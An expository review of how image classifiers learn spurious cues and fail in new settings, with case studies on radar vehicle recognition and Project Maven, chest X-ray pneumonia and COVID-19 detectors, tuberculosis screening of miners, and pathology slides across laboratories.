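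The background-only network fell from 75.6% to 6.9% in the new scenes, barely above the score obtainable from the mask's position alone, so what it had learned about the ground was useless there. The target-only network scored 30.8%, 8 points more than the network given the full image, and did better in each of the three new scenes. The surroundings most likely made recognition worse because the full-image network carried over a cue from the ground, which had predicted the label so well in training. Unfamiliar buildings and trees could also have confused that network, even if they resembled nothing it had learned to associate with a vehicle.

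But the surroundings account for only part of the failure. The full-image network lost 74 points, and hiding most of the background recovered 8 of them, about a ninth. The target-only network still lost almost 64 points. The background's true effect could be larger than 8 points, because Shaya's square was 80 pixels wide and the typical box around a vehicle was only 45, so a "target-only" image still included a good deal of ground. Even so, most of the loss probably has other causes.

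A vehicle's radar image can change with its surroundings. Liu and colleagues show the same SUV from the same angle in several scenes, and the images differ markedly. Buildings and trees block some of the pulses and weaken the vehicle's echo. Tall objects nearby can also add to the echo through an effect called layover. The top of a tree may be as far from the radar as the vehicle is, so its echo overlaps the vehicle's in the image. Neither change depends on the network having learned a spurious cue.

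The training set is also small and narrow. It has 19,584 images, a quarter as many as the test set, and 15,360 of them come from the sandstone scene. That is 384 for each of the 40 vehicle types, one for every combination of 12 directions, 4 depression angles, 2 radar frequencies and 4 polarizations. The sandstone images therefore show each vehicle from only 48 positions. Only 11 of the types also appear on bare soil. For the other 29, the training data doesn't show which parts of the image would stay the same on different ground.

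The same repetition may make the fall look larger than it is. If the held-out images from the training scenes were chosen at random, nearly all of them had close copies in the training set, so 96.8% overstates how well the network would recognize the vehicles from new positions, even on sandstone.

Differences in viewing direction probably matter less. The drone imaged the vehicles every 30° on sandstone but every 5° in the city, so many city images show directions missing from training. But it also used 30° steps at the factory, where the full-image network did almost as badly (23.9%) as in the city (22.2%).

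### When only the viewing angle changes

The scene split includes all four depression angles in both training and testing, so a change in depression angle cannot explain its results. Shaya tested that change separately by training networks on every possible choice of one, two or three angles out of 15°, 30°, 45° and 60°, then testing each network on the remaining angles. Each network was trained on 230 images per vehicle, so that the amount of data stayed the same however many angles were used.

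Accuracy depended mostly on the gap between the test angle and the nearest training angle, averaging 57% for a gap of 15°, 39% for 30° and 26% for 45°. More training angles did not help. With a gap of 15°, networks trained on one, two and three angles averaged 57.9%, 57.5% and 56.3%. Adding a more distant angle could reduce accuracy. For images at 45°, training at 30° gave 71.0%, but splitting the same number of training images between 15° and 30° gave 63.9%. This may not hold with more training images, which Shaya did not test.

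The depression angle affects, among other things, the length of the shadow in a radar image and which parts of the vehicle reflect most strongly. The vehicle's changed appearance could explain much of the loss. But the networks saw full images, and the ground also looks different from another angle, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the vehicle from that of the ground.

In another experiment, the viewing angle acted as a spurious cue. Military systems often compare images with a library of known vehicles, and these libraries have gaps. Shaya trained networks at 15° and 60° but left out the 60° images for ten of the 40 types. When tested at 60°, the networks identified those ten correctly only 9.0% of the time. Networks trained without any 60° images did better, at 22.4%.

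The networks seem to have learned to treat the look of a 60° image as a sign that the vehicle was one of the 30 types they had seen from that angle. They assigned 89.5% of the images of the missing types to one of those 30, compared with 75% for random guessing. They correctly identified 68.6% of the images of the 30 types, so a user would have had little reason to suspect a problem. Shaya suggests comparing the angle of each new image with the nearest angle in the library for each candidate vehicle, and sending the image to a human analyst when the gap is large.

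### A model trained on radar images

ConvNeXt was first trained on photographs, and a network first trained on radar images might rely more on the vehicles. SARATR-X is a foundation model, a large model pretrained on broad data and then adapted to particular tasks. Its developers pretrained it on about 180,000 radar images by hiding parts of each image and having the model fill them in. Shaya adapted it to both datasets and repeated the masking tests.

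With the vehicle hidden, SARATR-X scored 79.2% on MSTAR and 67.5% on ATRNet-STAR, compared with 73.3% and 63.3% for ConvNeXt. SARATR-X scored higher with every seed. The two models were about equal on full images, so the usual score would not have revealed the difference. Shaya concludes that SARATR-X relies more on the background. A model may learn a lot about terrain texture from filling in missing parts of images, because terrain takes up so much of each one, but Shaya has not tested this explanation.

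The conclusion goes somewhat beyond the measurement, which shows only that SARATR-X can get more information from the ground when the vehicle is hidden. The results in new scenes are more direct evidence of what it does when the vehicle is visible, and they are similar for the two models. Hiding the surroundings raised SARATR-X's accuracy by 9.3 points, from 16.8% to 26.1%, and ConvNeXt's by 8.0 points.

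The comparison also covers only one radar foundation model and one way of adapting it. Shaya had to enlarge the images to fit SARATR-X and did not tune the training settings of either model. Such details can affect the results. Shaya found ConvNeXt 6 points better than SARATR-X in new scenes, whereas Liu and colleagues found SARATR-X 3 points better. Both found that pretraining on radar images did not solve the problem of new scenes.

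Other researchers are trying to make the model itself separate vehicles from clutter. The network that scored highest in Liu and colleagues' tests on new scenes, with 33.6%, learns to outline the vehicle as well as name it. Drawing outlines by hand takes a lot of work, so *Learning Object-Centric Representations in SAR Images with Multi-Level Feature Fusion* (Jang, Cho and Kim, 2025) presents a method that does not need them. It combines features from SARATR-X with simpler measurements of local radar echoes, and divides each image into a vehicle part and a background part. On ATRNet-STAR's random split it separated vehicles better than earlier methods, but the region it found overlapped the true one by only 37% on average. Better separation should make a recognizer depend less on the ground, but it would not restore a vehicle's echo that a building has blocked.

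### Reports from military systems

Researchers can hide parts of a benchmark image and retrain the classifier, but accounts of military systems usually give only an accuracy figure and a description of what changed.

In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. According to the Defense One article *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first received data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an angle, then from another sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was right perhaps 25% of the time but was 90% confident that it was right. He blamed the Air Force for giving it the wrong training data.

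The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, and Simpson did not mention any spurious cue. The change of angle alone might explain the failure. In Shaya's experiments, a 45° gap reduced accuracy to 26%, though with different sensors and targets. The program's misplaced confidence doesn't identify the cause either, since a model can be confidently wrong for many reasons.

The Pentagon started Project Maven, a much larger effort, in 2017 to find objects in drone video. It grew into the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines satellite images, drone video, radar and other intelligence. *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields* (York, 2024) cites figures from Bloomberg in which soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, falling to 30% in snow. The figures cover several kinds of images, not just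 radar.

Snow replaces the ground that a model learned from, but it can also cover part of a vehicle, and snowy weather makes for poor images, so failure in snow is not enough to show a carried cue. A March 2026 Air Force Times article attributes the rate below 30% to adverse conditions in general, such as bad weather or poor visibility. To show that the change of ground was responsible, someone would have to find that Maven recognized vehicles on bare soil but missed equally visible ones on snow.

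Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the project, described similar failures in a 2026 interview with The Wire China. Once the algorithms worked well enough in deserts, the military tried them in the Philippines, where their accuracy fell to 30% or lower. Manson mentioned that the objects were different and the background was largely green. In Ukraine, the algorithms could not recognize tanks or tell which ones had lost their turrets, and they failed on objects in snow.

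The military then collected images of Russian tanks in Ukraine and had its contractors retrain the algorithms. Detection scores that had dropped to between 10% and 30% began to recover. The recovery shows that the earlier training data were inadequate, but it doesn't show whether the problem was the background, the appearance of the tanks or both, because new local images would help in each case. Neither Simpson's account nor the reports on Maven identify a spurious cue.

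Some of Maven's early errors did not come from a move to new terrain. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, Kraus (2026) writes that the first algorithms went to Somalia in 2017, where special operations troops found them useless and disconnected them. The algorithms were later sometimes helpful, but more than half of their detections were still wrong.

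Maven's use has grown greatly since the 2024 figures. In March 2026, a Pentagon memo made it a program of record, which gives it dedicated funding, and the US used it that spring in its war with Iran. By September, it had more than 100,000 users (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*) and had replaced "six, eight, ten" other data systems, according to an official quoted in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). In October, the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

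These numbers describe the whole platform, and object recognition is only one part of it, so growth in use is weak evidence that recognition has improved. Air Force Times was still citing the 2024 accuracy figures in March 2026. Manson said that the military had been collecting images of Chinese ships since 2023 and could now recognize a Chinese destroyer, but that accuracy was still lower than anyone would want. One cause she gave was that a little ocean spray on the lens can interrupt tracking on a boat with a single camera.

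## Chest X-rays from different hospitals

Hospital archives allow better-controlled tests than the reports on Maven because researchers can choose how many X-rays to include from each hospital and how many of those come from sick patients. The possible spurious cue is the hospital. If pneumonia is common at one hospital and rare at another, a network can predict the diagnosis fairly well by recognizing where an X-ray comes from.

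In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested this on 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital and the Indiana University network.

| | NIH | Mount Sinai | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 112,120 | 42,396 | 3,807 |
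| Patients | 30,805 | 12,904 | 3,683 |
| Average age | 46.9 | 63.2 | 49.6 |
| X-rays showing pneumonia | 1.2% | 34.2% | 1.0% |

Part of the gap in pneumonia rates reflects real differences between the patients. Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays came from portable machines, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all of Indiana's patients were outpatients. But the labels also differ, because Mount Sinai used a program that counted an X-ray as positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia even as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other two hospitals. Labeling differences alone can lower a model's score at a new hospital. *Toward universal representations of the living* (Vallée, 2026) treats them as a separate cause of failure, alongside shortcut learning and changes in the mix of patients.

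Zech and colleagues trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. They kept each patient's X-rays together, so that no patient from these two hospitals appeared in both training and testing. The AUCs were:

| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
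| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The jointly trained network's score fell from 0.931 internally to 0.815 at Indiana, though that was still the highest Indiana score of the three networks. The internal score is the unusual one, because on either hospital's images alone, the joint network did about as well as a network trained only on that hospital. It scored far higher only when the test mixed images from the two hospitals.

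### Ranking patients by hospital alone

The AUC compares a random positive case with a random negative one, and ties count as half. Suppose a rule ignores the image and gives every Mount Sinai patient a high score and every NIH patient a low one. The joint test set had 8,388 X-rays from Mount Sinai and 22,062 from NIH. At the published prevalences, they divide like this:

| | With pneumonia | Without pneumonia |
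|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 2,869 | 5,519 |
| NIH | 265 | 21,797 |

Mount Sinai therefore supplies 91.5% of the positive cases, and NIH supplies 79.8% of the negative ones. In a random pair of one positive and one negative case, the probability that the positive comes from Mount Sinai and the negative from NIH is 0.915 × 0.798 = 0.730, and the rule ranks such a pair correctly. The probability that both come from the same hospital, which makes a tie, is 0.915 × 0.202 + 0.085 × 0.798 = 0.253. The AUC is 0.730 + 0.253/2, or about 0.857.

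Zech and colleagues reported 0.861 for this rule. The small difference arises because about 36% of the Mount Sinai test images showed pneumonia, slightly more than in the hospital's whole collection. The 36% follows from the published accuracy, sensitivity and specificity. The rule uses no information about the lungs, yet it beat the network trained on NIH images and matched the one trained on Mount Sinai images.

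The same arithmetic explains the 0.931. Nearly three-quarters of the pairs in the joint test match a Mount Sinai patient who has pneumonia with an NIH patient who doesn't. Since the joint network did only moderately well within each hospital, it can reach 0.931 overall only by ranking at least 97% of those mixed pairs correctly. The networks trained on a single hospital could not have learned that pneumonia was more common at Mount Sinai, yet by the same calculation the NIH network ranked roughly 80% of the mixed pairs correctly and the Mount Sinai network roughly 90%. Some of the separation must therefore come from something other than that learned difference, perhaps from sicker patients at Mount Sinai, with joint training adding the rest.

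A separate network, trained to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images, over 99.9% in both cases. It was right for 95.6% of Indiana's. One clue was the metal letter that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark the patient's left or right side, but the network could identify the hospital without it. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so cropping out the letter would leave most of the cue in place.

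Training at a single hospital doesn't remove the problem either. Another network sorted 6,254 of Mount Sinai's portable X-rays by whether they came from inpatient wards or the emergency department, without error. Pneumonia appeared in 41.1% of the inpatient images and 32.8% of the emergency ones. Zech and colleagues later looked through the images and found that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers and that the hospital stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. The pneumonia network could have used this difference, but they did not test whether it did.

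### Changing only the gap between hospitals

A network that can recognize the hospital might still not use that information when diagnosing pneumonia. To test this, Zech and colleagues built five artificial groups, each with 10,000 patients from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai. In every group, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and men and women had it equally often. The researchers divided the pneumonia cases between the hospitals differently in each group. They trained a network on each group and tested it on held-out patients from the same group and on Indiana's X-rays. The third column below gives the result of the arithmetic above for each group.

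| Pneumonia at NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | AUC from hospital alone | Internal AUC | External AUC (Indiana) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.758 | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.711 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.500 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.711 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.758 | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the gap between the two hospitals' rates widened, the internal AUC rose and the AUC at Indiana fell. When the rates were equal, the internal and external AUCs were nearly the same.

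This is much stronger evidence than the drop from 0.931 to 0.815, which many things could explain: Indiana's patients were outpatients, its machines may have been different, and its X-rays were labeled by human curators rather than a program. In the experiment, all of these stay fixed from row to row. If they were enough to cause the failure, the network trained on equal rates should have failed at Indiana too. Moving cases to either hospital also raised the internal score. If pneumonia were simply easier to see in Mount Sinai's images, only moving cases there would have raised it.

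The evidence from the internal scores is stronger than the evidence from the external ones. Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, and the interval for the equal group (0.645 to 0.819) overlaps with the one for the group with the lowest score (0.552 to 0.730). Moving cases between hospitals also changes which cases the network learns from. The equal group contains many examples of pneumonia from each hospital, and that variety may have helped at Indiana regardless of any cue. However, it can't explain why the internal score rose with the gap. The simplest explanation is that the networks used the hospital to predict pneumonia.

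Indiana's low prevalence of pneumonia also reduced the share of alarms that were correct. When Zech and colleagues set the threshold to catch about 95% of pneumonia cases, 28% of the joint network's alarms were correct on the joint test set but only 1.3% at Indiana. Most of that fall would have happened without a carried cue, because even with the same rate of false alarms among healthy patients, only about 3% of alarms at Indiana would have been correct.

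### COVID-19 detectors

NIH and Mount Sinai each had patients with and without pneumonia, so the hospital only partly predicted the diagnosis. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, developers often took all their positive X-rays from one source and all their negative ones from another. Any difference between the sources then predicted the label perfectly. Joseph Janizek, a researcher at the University of Washington, called this "worst-case confounding" in an article from the university's Allen School (2021). He pointed out that the usual corrections fail on such data. They are meant to stop a model from using the source, but here the source and the diagnosis are the same variable.

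In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) built detectors in the same way. Their first dataset combined 408 positive X-rays, collected from figures in scientific papers and from websites, with the 112,120 NIH images as negatives. The second dataset was meant to be cleaner, with all its images coming from the Valencia region of Spain and published by a single research team. However, the negatives came from one hospital and the positives from several, at different times.

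| Trained on | Internal AUC | AUC on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Papers, websites and NIH | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Valencia region | 0.995 | 0.70 |

DeGrave and colleagues noted that the first detector lost about half of its advantage over chance, which is a score of 0.5. The Valencia detector lost even more, so taking both classes from one region did not prevent the drop.

DeGrave and colleagues tried to rule out other explanations for the gap. Simpler models had the same gap. The labels might also have meant different things, because authors tend to publish X-rays with visible signs of COVID-19, whereas the Spanish positives were based on laboratory tests and some of those patients' lungs may have looked normal. But the gap remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease.

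The researchers then tried to identify the cues, starting with saliency maps. These sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the left-right markers, arrows drawn on published figures, the edges of the image and the diaphragm. Next, the researchers trained a pair of generative networks to make negative X-rays resemble positive ones and vice versa. The generated images had cloudier or clearer lungs, consistent with the effects of real disease, and the detector classified them as intended. But the networks also frequently added or removed markers and changed the brightness of the borders.

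Both methods suggest cues without proving that the detector depends on them, so DeGrave and colleagues also edited X-rays by hand. When they swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image, the detector's odds of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from about one in a million to about even. Only four of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size raised the score more. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the picture, where they tended to be in the positive images, also raised the odds. The detector therefore responded to a marker and to the patient's position, but each example involved only one or two X-rays, so the edits don't show how much of the lost performance came from each cue.

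The external AUC of 0.76 may still overstate the networks' performance, because some cues remained useful across the two datasets. The difference in patient positioning between positives and negatives appeared in both, and networks could recognize the direction of the X-ray beam in both. Radiographers often use a different direction for patients too sick to stand, so beam direction can help predict the diagnosis. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that testing at another hospital can fail to reveal a shortcut if the hospitals share it.

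The opposite mistake is to assume that a large drop always comes from a cue tied to the source. In *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers*, Menéndez Fernández-Miranda, Marqués Fraguela and colleagues (2024) trained a COVID-19 detector on 300 X-rays from a single machine model at one Spanish hospital, half of them positive. The source could not predict the label, because every training image had the same one. They then tested the detector on sets of 94 X-rays, also half positive:

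| Test images | Fall in AUC |
|---|---|
| Second hospital, same Fujifilm model | 0.098 |
| Second hospital, Carestream machine | 0.189 |
| Second hospital, General Electric machine | 0.335 |

The last drop reduced the detector's performance to chance. The General Electric machine converts X-ray exposure into pixel brightness on a linear scale, while the other two use a logarithmic scale, so the same lungs produce different images. The drop is best understood as the result of this change in appearance. The detector may have learned some other cue at the first hospital, where the COVID-19 patients had symptoms and the healthy controls did not, but differences in prevalence between hospitals or machines played no part.

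### How widespread the problem was

In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020) reviewed papers from January to October 2020 on models that diagnosed COVID-19 or predicted its course from chest X-rays or CT scans. They found 2,212 papers, removed the irrelevant and poorly documented ones, and examined the remaining 61 in detail. They judged that none of the models was of potential clinical use.

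Of the 61 papers, 16 used a collection of pneumonia X-rays from children aged one to five as a control group. A model trained on these and on X-rays of adults with COVID-19 can score well by telling children from adults. Other papers relied on what Roberts and colleagues called "Frankenstein datasets", existing datasets that people had combined and released under new names. Developers could then train and test on the same images without knowing it. One paper reported an external test on a dataset that included its training data, and 47 of the 61 papers had only an internal test.

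Roberts and colleagues also cited an experiment by Maguolo and Nanni, who blacked out the lungs and could still identify which collection an X-ray came from, with AUCs between 0.92 and nearly 1.

Roberts and colleagues assessed how researchers had built and reported their models but did not run the models in new hospitals, so their review does not show that 61 models failed because of shortcuts. They also objected to small samples, missing details about training, and thresholds chosen on the test data. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcut learning as one major reason why clinically useful models were lacking. That is plausible given how many datasets made shortcuts easy to learn, but the review doesn't measure how much shortcut learning contributed.

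The models probably harmed few patients. In the Allen School article, Alex DeGrave said that complete information was unavailable, but that clinical use of the models his team had studied was probably "rare or nonexistent", because doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test. At least one of the models, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, though it was unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research.

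Later datasets were better in some respects. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that check whether particular cues, such as sharpness or contrast, differ between positive and negative X-rays. The networks detected both cues in COVIDx, an early open collection from computer scientists, and neither in three collections assembled by medical professionals. One of those three was BIMCV, whose positive X-rays DeGrave and colleagues had used in their Valencia dataset. A collection can thus be free of the cues someone checks for and still create a shortcut when a developer combines it with negatives from elsewhere.

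### Chest drains

A cue can also come from medical care that is much the same in every hospital. A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, which can make the lung collapse. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube, called a chest drain, to let the air out. The drain shows up clearly on an X-ray, often more clearly than the pneumothorax.

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a network that Zech had trained on the NIH collection. A radiologist reviewed its mistakes and found that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed were in patients without a drain. The radiologist then checked every pneumothorax case in the test set and found a drain in 80% of them. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without.

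This is the reverse of what a doctor needs, because patients with a drain have already been diagnosed and treated, while an untreated pneumothorax can kill. An emergency department that used the network to find new cases would depend on its performance on patients without drains, which the overall score hides. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models*, a paper from November 2026, found that average accuracy still hides failures of this kind in newer models that combine images and text.

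The difference between 0.94 and 0.77 doesn't prove the network looked at the drain. Doctors may drain larger pneumothoraces, which are easier to see, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues thought the labels were also more reliable for cases with drains. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) gives better evidence, because its networks were more confident that a patient had a pneumothorax when a drain was present, even if the patient didn't have a pneumothorax. The size of the pneumothorax can't explain the higher confidence in those patients. Patients with drains may differ in other visible ways, so adding or removing a drain in the same X-ray would be a more direct test.

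As with the rulers in skin-cancer photographs, whether the drain is a spurious cue depends on where the network is used. In another hospital's archive, where most pneumothorax patients also have drains, the cue would still work, and the network would probably do well on an external test. The cue would fail when the network moved from treated to untreated patients, even in the hospital where the training images came from. Zech and colleagues warned of the same failure in emergency departments, but neither they nor Oakden-Rayner and colleagues documented such a failure in actual use.

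### Tuberculosis readers and former miners

Commercial programs already read chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis. The World Health Organization recommends programs of this type in place of human readers for screening people aged 15 and over. South Africa's former gold miners are a difficult group for these programs because many have silicosis, lung scarring from inhaled silica dust, which can look like tuberculosis or hide it.

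In *The Case for Local AI Development*, Terespolsky, Yassi and colleagues (2026) argue that imported programs fail such patients, partly because of shortcut learning. They cite an evaluation on miners' X-rays in which the best program reached an AUC above 0.98 when separating diseased lungs from normal ones. The best AUC was 0.81 when the programs had to pick out tuberculosis in a group that also included patients with silicosis or both diseases. The evaluation dates from 2020, so newer versions may do better.

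Both figures come from miners in the same region, and the drop to 0.81 followed a change in the comparison, not in the environment. Tuberculosis is harder to tell from a scarred lung than from a healthy one, which is enough to explain the drop without a hospital or scanner cue. Torralba and Efros's car detectors similarly did worse when the pictures without cars came from unfamiliar collections.

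Terespolsky and colleagues also ran their own tests, using about 2,000 miners' X-rays and a public research model instead of a commercial program. They made a map that places X-rays close together if the model represents them similarly. On the map, images from an international collection formed separate groups for people with and without tuberculosis. The miners' images formed a single separate cluster, in which people with and without tuberculosis were mixed together.

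The map shows that the model handles the miners' X-rays differently, but silicosis, old tuberculosis scars and different X-ray machines could each produce that cluster. The international images separate neatly into healthy and sick patients, but that collection combines images from several regions. If the healthy and sick patients came from different sources, the model could have separated them by source instead of by disease, as the COVID-19 detectors did.

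The study's clearest example of a shortcut comes from three models that detect nodules, or small spots in the lungs. On one X-ray, the most accurate model, at 95.46%, focused on a letter "J" in the corner, while a model with 80.22% accuracy focused on the actual nodule. The X-ray came from an international collection because the miners' images lacked the labels needed for this test, and the example shows only where each model focused in that one image. It illustrates how high accuracy can hide reliance on a spurious cue, but it isn't evidence that a commercial program carried such a cue over to the miners' X-rays.

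Other South African studies suggest that the patients explain the poor performance. In *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey*, Qin, Van der Walt and colleagues (2024) tested 12 commercial programs on 774 people from a national survey, using laboratory tests to determine who had tuberculosis. The two best programs had AUCs of about 0.90. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Chest X-ray Computer-Aided Detection Software*, three programs scored between 0.87 and 0.91 among people who lived with a tuberculosis patient, though only 23 of the 483 participants had the disease at the start. Such scores would be hard to explain if South African machines or hospitals were enough to make these programs fail.

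Nearly all the programs that Qin and colleagues tested did worse in people aged 55 or over than in those under 35, and several did worse in people who had had tuberculosis before. Among people without current tuberculosis, the program qXR, at a threshold of 0.5, correctly cleared 87.3% of those who had never had the disease but only 37.3% of those who had. Healed tuberculosis leaves scars, which also make X-rays harder for people to read. *PET–CT benchmarked detection and 5-year progression of asymptomatic tuberculosis* likewise found that three commercial programs gave higher scores to people whose scans showed inactive tuberculosis than to people with other lesions or normal lungs. Silicosis could cause false alarms in a similar way, but Qin and colleagues had too few people with it to test this.

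Some apparent failures come from the choice of threshold. An earlier evaluation found that a threshold score of 50 on the program CAD4TB caught about 90% of cases. In Qin and colleagues' survey, the same threshold caught only 64.0%, and catching 90% required lowering it to 3. A clinic can fix this without retraining the program by choosing a threshold based on local patients, but a lower threshold produces more false alarms.

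So for the miners, a difficult patient population is the better-supported explanation, and nobody has shown a carried contextual cue. The two can be hard to separate in principle. A program trained where few people have other lung diseases may learn that almost any scarring means tuberculosis. Like a spurious cue, that rule works in training and fails among miners, but it relies on scarring in the lungs, which any reader has to interpret. A cue from the machine or the clinic would need a different remedy. To look for one, researchers could compare miners with other patients X-rayed on the same machine, and similar miners X-rayed on different machines. If the errors varied with the machine, they could then swap markers and borders between X-rays, as DeGrave and colleagues did, and see whether the program's score changed.

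## Tissue slides from different laboratories

Tissue images also carry traces of the hospital they came from, and more steps can leave such traces than with X-rays. A laboratory freezes a piece of tissue or preserves it in formalin and wax, cuts it into very thin slices, and stains them. The stain hematoxylin turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin turns most of the rest pink. A scanner then makes a digital slide, an image so large that models usually work on small patches of it. Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) write in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures* that every step contributes to a signature that differs between hospitals. The colors depend on the stain's recipe and how long the tissue sits in it. Scanners differ in calibration and resolution, and the hospitals also have different patients.

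For *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance of pathology foundation models* (2026), Chai, Chen and colleagues cut neighboring slices from 14 tumors and sent one slice from each tumor to each of 30 British hospital laboratories. The laboratories stained the slices by their usual procedures, and the researchers scanned the slides on three scanners. The colors grouped mostly by scanner, even though the laboratories' stains differed visibly.

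Rescanning slides can show how much the scanner affects a model. In *Impact of rescanning and normalization on convolutional neural network performance*, Swiderska-Chadaj, de Bel and colleagues (2020) trained a prostate cancer detector whose AUC was 0.98 on internal data but 0.83 on 50 external slides. Rescanning those slides on a scanner used for the training data raised the AUC to 0.88, recovering a third of the loss. On a second external set, the AUC barely changed, from 0.92 to 0.91. These figures are uncertain with so few slides, but the scanner doesn't seem to explain most of the loss.

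### The Cancer Genome Atlas

The Cancer Genome Atlas is a public collection of more than 20,000 digital slides from many hospitals, with clinical and genetic data on the patients. Researchers have used it to train models that predict mutations, survival and other traits from a slide, including some that pathologists can't see under a microscope.

Howard and colleagues trained networks to identify which site had submitted a slide, for six types of cancer. The average AUC ranged from 0.964 to 0.998. A network that received only clinical facts about the patients, such as age and tumor stage, averaged 0.623, so recorded differences between patients explain little of the slide networks' performance. Stain normalization, which adjusts the colors of all slides to a common standard, left the average AUC above 0.85 for every cancer. It reduced some differences in color but had little effect on texture.

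Many traits were more common at some sites than at others, so a classifier could use the site as a shortcut, like the hospital in the pneumonia X-rays. To measure the effect of this, Howard and colleagues split the patients into three parts, then trained on two and tested on the third, using each part once for testing. They first allowed patients from the same site to be spread across all three parts. Then they repeated the procedure with each site confined to a single part, so that no site appeared in both training and testing. They used an optimization program to group the sites so that the trait was about equally common in each part.

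Across 58 traits, keeping sites separate lowered the AUC by 0.069 on average. Of the 56 traits that the networks could predict when sites were mixed, 51 had a lower AUC and 20 were no longer detectable. Some of the larger drops were:

| Trait | AUC, sites mixed | AUC, sites separate |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic ancestry (breast cancer) | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| RHOA mutation (head and neck cancer) | 0.733 | 0.470 |
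| RNF43 mutation (colorectal cancer) | 0.688 | 0.494 |
| ALK gene fusion (squamous lung cancer) | 0.678 | 0.404 |

Traits with a clear basis in the tissue's appearance held up much better. The AUC hardly changed for estrogen receptor status in breast cancer or for tumor grade in kidney cancer. Several mutations also remained detectable, including TP53 in breast cancer.

Reliance on the site better explains most of the large drops than unfamiliar stains do. Keeping sites separate also means testing on unfamiliar stains, which could have caused some of the losses, but they should also have lowered the scores for grade and receptor status. Some of the mutations were rare enough that chance could have affected their scores.

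Slides from the University of Chicago, the only site in the breast cancer data where most patients had African ancestry, give more direct evidence. Networks that had trained on other Chicago slides were wrong more often when they predicted African ancestry for Chicago patients than networks that had not. This would be expected if they had learned to associate Chicago's signature with African ancestry. However, the test covered only 20 patients, three of whom had European ancestry.

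### Camelyon17

The Camelyon17 dataset concerns whether breast cancer has spread to a lymph node, which pathologists can see. The WILDS version has 455,954 patches from 50 slides at five Dutch hospitals, and a model must decide whether the center of each patch contains tumor. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) describes training on 302,436 patches from three hospitals and testing on 85,054 from another, with the fifth hospital available for choosing settings. Tumor and normal patches are equally common in the training and test sets, so a change in prevalence can't explain a loss of accuracy.

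Wizwand's leaderboard *Tumor detection on CAMELYON17-WILDS (test)* lists 70.3% accuracy at the test hospital for a network trained in the standard way. A later rerun in *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reached 96.6% on unseen patches from the training hospitals, but 78.7% and 67.3% at the other two hospitals.

The original results also varied between training runs. Koh and colleagues trained the network ten times, changing only the random seed. Accuracy at the training hospitals was consistently high, but accuracy at the test hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points. Some runs did well everywhere, but there was no reliable way to identify them from the training and validation data. Koh and colleagues therefore ask anyone submitting a result on this dataset to report ten runs instead of the usual three.

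The design of the dataset affects both of the scores being compared. The internal test patches come from the same 30 slides as the training patches, which inflates the internal score. Each hospital contributed only ten slides, and *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark of pathology models, notes that the tumor patches are concentrated in two or three of those ten. The score at the test hospital therefore depends on very few tumors.

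Color differences explain much of the loss in performance. In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026), a network had an AUC of about 0.998 at the training hospitals and 0.754 at a new one. Stain normalization, with a single training patch as the reference, raised the AUC at the new hospital to 0.984 and nearly eliminated the variation between runs. A random color change of the same mathematical form lowered it to 0.631, so altering the colors helps only if it makes slides from different hospitals more alike.

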